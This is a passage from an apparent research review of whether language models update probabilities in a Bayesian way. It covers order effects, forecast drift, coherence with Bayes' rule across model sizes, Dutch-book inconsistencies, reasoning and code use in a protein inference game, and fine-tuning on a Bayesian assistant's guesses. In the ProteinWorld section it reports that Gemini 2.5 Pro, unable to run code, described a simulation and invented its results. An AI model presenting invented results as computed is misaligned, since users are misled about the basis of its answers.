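Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative result but ask how much the inconsistency costs. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 when the examples come in one order and 0.5 when they come in another. The average of the two forecasts is exactly right. Someone who uses a single order picked at random loses about 0.031 bits more than the correct predictor. In general,

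average extra loss of one ordering = extra loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using only one ordering.

Both terms on the right are at least zero. A Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data has no ordering cost, but a model can have a small ordering cost without being exactly Bayesian.

After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts had a log loss 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian forecasts on coin flips and 0.039 bits higher on a source with four symbols. The differences for Qwen2.5-14B were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. Each scored forecast was 99% the model's and 1% uniform, so that no outcome had a probability near zero. These differences are weak evidence about a model's prior, because after 256 observations almost any sensible method gives nearly the same forecast, including one that just repeats the observed frequencies.

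Shorter prompts are more informative. With four observations from the four-symbol source, the 7B model's averaged forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The model's forecasts were not consistently closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the rule of adding one to every count. That rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior, so this comparison can't distinguish Bayesian from non-Bayesian prediction.

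Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to position encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in a transformer's input. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, without changing the weights or the text, the variance between orderings fell about 21-fold. The forecasts didn't improve, and log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example did matter, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

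They also trained small transformers on coin flips with and without position encoding. Without it, the order effect was zero to within rounding error, as the design guaranteed by pooling information from all positions regardless of order. Adding any of the four kinds of encoding they tried brought back some order dependence, though it was tiny on average. Over 200 flips, even the worst order they sampled increased the loss by less than 0.01 bits per flip.

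In practical tasks, the amount by which order dependence worsens forecasts varies a lot. On the MMLU exam questions, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. When the prompts contained passages of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging lowered the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging over orders also can't correct a bias that is the same in every order, so the phrase "Bayesian in expectation" is stronger than the results support.

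### Forecasts that drift and then settle

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the martingale test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers still in the input. Because each question has only a few possible answers, they could read the probability of each directly. With Llama 3.1 8B on a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

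They suggest that the accumulating answers give the model a summary of its uncertainty. In support of this, the drift shrank when they began the list with five answers sampled separately from the model. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B to make their early forecasts match their later ones, which substantially reduced the drift on all three question sets. Combining fine-tuning with the sampled answers reduced it most.

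A stable forecast may be less accurate. Llama answered 78% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers averaged its repeated answers without any sampled answers to start from. Starting from five sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Fine-tuning often, but not always, improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the AI2-ARC science questions, the calibration error was 0.125 for direct answers, while the fine-tuned model's was 0.085 with five sampled answers and 0.194 with one.

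Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient, and a steady average doesn't establish the property. A model that picks answer A with probability 0.6 and then repeats its first answer forever would pass, because its forecast for A becomes 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest, which still averages 0.6. So these results rebut the claim that forecasts drift without end, but they don't show what prior, if any, underlies the settled forecasts.

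The same condition can be applied to a model's written reasoning. According to *Martingale Score* (2025), a Bayesian reasoner's starting belief should not predict which direction that belief will move. If beliefs above 50% tend to rise during reasoning and those below tend to fall, the reasoning reinforces the starting view, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

### Whether larger models are more consistent

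Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared a model's updates with its own likelihoods. One of their prompts leads up to the words "My favourite author is", and the researchers record the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". They then add a piece of evidence, the statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and record the probabilities again. Separately, they measure how probable the model finds that statement after each author's name. By Bayes' rule,

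change in log odds between the authors = log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)].

Nothing in a transformer forces the two sides to agree, because they come from texts that present the same facts in opposite orders. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and preceding conversation. The table compares a small and a large model from each family. The slope shows how far the log odds moved for each unit that Bayes' rule required:

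| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

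Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks.

The coefficient doesn't measure the size of updates, however. A model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Measured by the slope, all the models updated too little. With the largest slope in the table, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 would multiply them by about 3.8. Noise in the estimated likelihoods may explain some of this shortfall, since it would also flatten the slope. The results cover only base models with up to about 15 billion parameters, so they don't show whether instruction tuning preserves the trend.

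### Bets that a model is sure to lose

These tests read probabilities from models that answer immediately. Newer models can write out their reasoning first, and some can run code. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much these abilities help.

The first test was for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would win. Someone who used those probabilities as prices and bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome would spend $1.05 and get back exactly $1. The model also gave Nvidia's share price an 80% chance of closing below $150 during 2026 and a 90% chance of closing below $140, although any close below $140 is also below $150.

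The test had 30 scenarios, ten each for events and their opposites, nested events, and different wordings of one event. When each question had its own chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B gave exploitable answers in more than half the scenarios of almost every type. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, Gemma gave exploitable answers in only one scenario, and Qwen's rate also fell markedly.

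The rate of inconsistency across chats is high partly because the test counted any discrepancy, even one percentage point, and the models' answers varied somewhat at random. The low rate within a chat is also easy to explain, since a model with its earlier answer of 50% in context only has to subtract it from 100%. Still, consistency that depends on having earlier answers in context is weak evidence for a stable set of beliefs in the weights.

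### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and after each answer it rates how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. They checked these ratings against the model's own judgements of single questions. Suppose the model gives an otter a 95% chance of a yes to "Does it swim?" and a 98% chance of a yes to "Is it a mammal?". After two yeses, the otter's weight should be proportional to 0.95 × 0.98. The test measures consistency, so a model with wrong ideas about otters could still pass.

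ProteinWorld has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the language model. A program generates eight protein classes with made-up names and random statistics for eight hidden attributes. It also generates six experiments that reveal something about those attributes. The prompt gives the prior and every formula, and the model must work out the probability of each class from the results and choose the next experiment. The answer has an exact formula in the simple version but requires simulation in the hard version.

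Without reasoning, none of the five models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.6 35B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4) updated accurately in either game. By the end, each gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian player did.

In one example, a single experiment in a four-protein world produced a result that was 29 times as probable under a protein called Xylocorein as under one called Nebulase, and practically impossible under the other two. With equal priors, Xylocorein should get 96.7% and Nebulase 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B ranked them correctly but gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. With reasoning, it calculated each density step by step and gave exactly the correct probabilities.

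With reasoning switched on, all three models that have a reasoning mode came close to the exact answers in the simple ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian player. In 20 Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic mistakes or calculations cut off before they finished. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already right.

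Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities after two experiments in a world with four proteins:

| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

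Gemini recognised without prompting that the problem needed simulation, but it couldn't run one, so it described a simulation and invented the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced some of the distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins whose correct combined probability was 42%, which no later evidence could restore. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and over the full set of runs it performed about as well as the Bayesian player. Without code, Gemma 4 31B went straight to a rough approximation instead of inventing a simulation.

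### Calculating with a prior and having one

ProteinWorld's prompt includes the prior, so a correct answer shows that the model can apply Bayes' rule to assumptions it is given. A model that calculates correctly would give a different answer if the prompt included a different prior. The result therefore doesn't show which proteins, or which explanations in general, the model would favour if it were given no prior.

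An implicit prior fills that gap, and it can disagree with the model's written calculation. Asked about a coin that has landed heads three times in four flips, a model might write down a uniform prior and calculate 0.667, while its immediate next-word probabilities lean further towards heads, as they did in the coin-flip study. Writing out the steps bypasses this lean for as long as the model does it, but doesn't remove it.

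In most real problems, nobody supplies the prior or the likelihoods. A model reasoning about why an experiment failed has to choose the candidate explanations and their starting probabilities itself. Biases from training can affect those choices, even if the arithmetic that follows is correct. 20 Questions is closer to this situation, because the model proposes the animals and judges the answers. But the test compares the model only with its own judgements, and the scoring treats every candidate as equally likely at the start.

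### Training on a Bayesian assistant's guesses

Fine-tuning can also improve updating without any written calculation. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then sees which one the user wanted. The user's preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time stay fixed but hidden. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to apply Bayes' rule exactly. Starting from a uniform prior, it picks the user's flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

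Language models improved little over the rounds. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, say that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on conversations in which the assistant was always right. They then tested all of them on hotels, and on real products from a simulated web shop, without further training. The table shows accuracy in the final round:

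| Model | Fine-tuning | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
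| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training on Bayesian guesses works better than training on the users' real choices, probably because the guesses are less noisy examples of how to use the evidence. A Bayesian guess depends only on what the assistant has seen, while the correct answer in early rounds depends largely on tastes the user hasn't revealed yet. In theory, training on the real choices with log loss should also produce a Bayesian recommender, given enough data, but there were only ten conversations per user.

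The skill transferred well but not completely. It carried over to flights described by up to eight features instead of four. In web shopping, the models did worse than models fine-tuned directly on shopping data, and training Qwen on the Bayesian guesses was only three points better than training it on correct answers.

With 500 human participants as users, the fine-tuned models again improved from round to round. The original models started well, apparently because most people do want cheap flights. Their prior from pretraining suited real customers better than it suited simulated users whose tastes were spread evenly, but they couldn't move away from that prior and didn't improve in later rounds.

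*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the fine-tuned Gemma models more closely. The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either figure. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the assistant, its choices were still fairly sensible, with 52% of its probability going to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the last.

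Linear probes could decode beliefs about the user's tastes from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the one trained with Bayesian teaching. Changing those beliefs inside that model changed its recommendations, but only partly as Bayes' rule requires. When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied its beliefs into the model trained on correct answers, that model's recommendations improved but remained worse than those of the Bayesian-trained model. This suggests that Bayesian teaching had improved both the beliefs and how the model uses them to choose.
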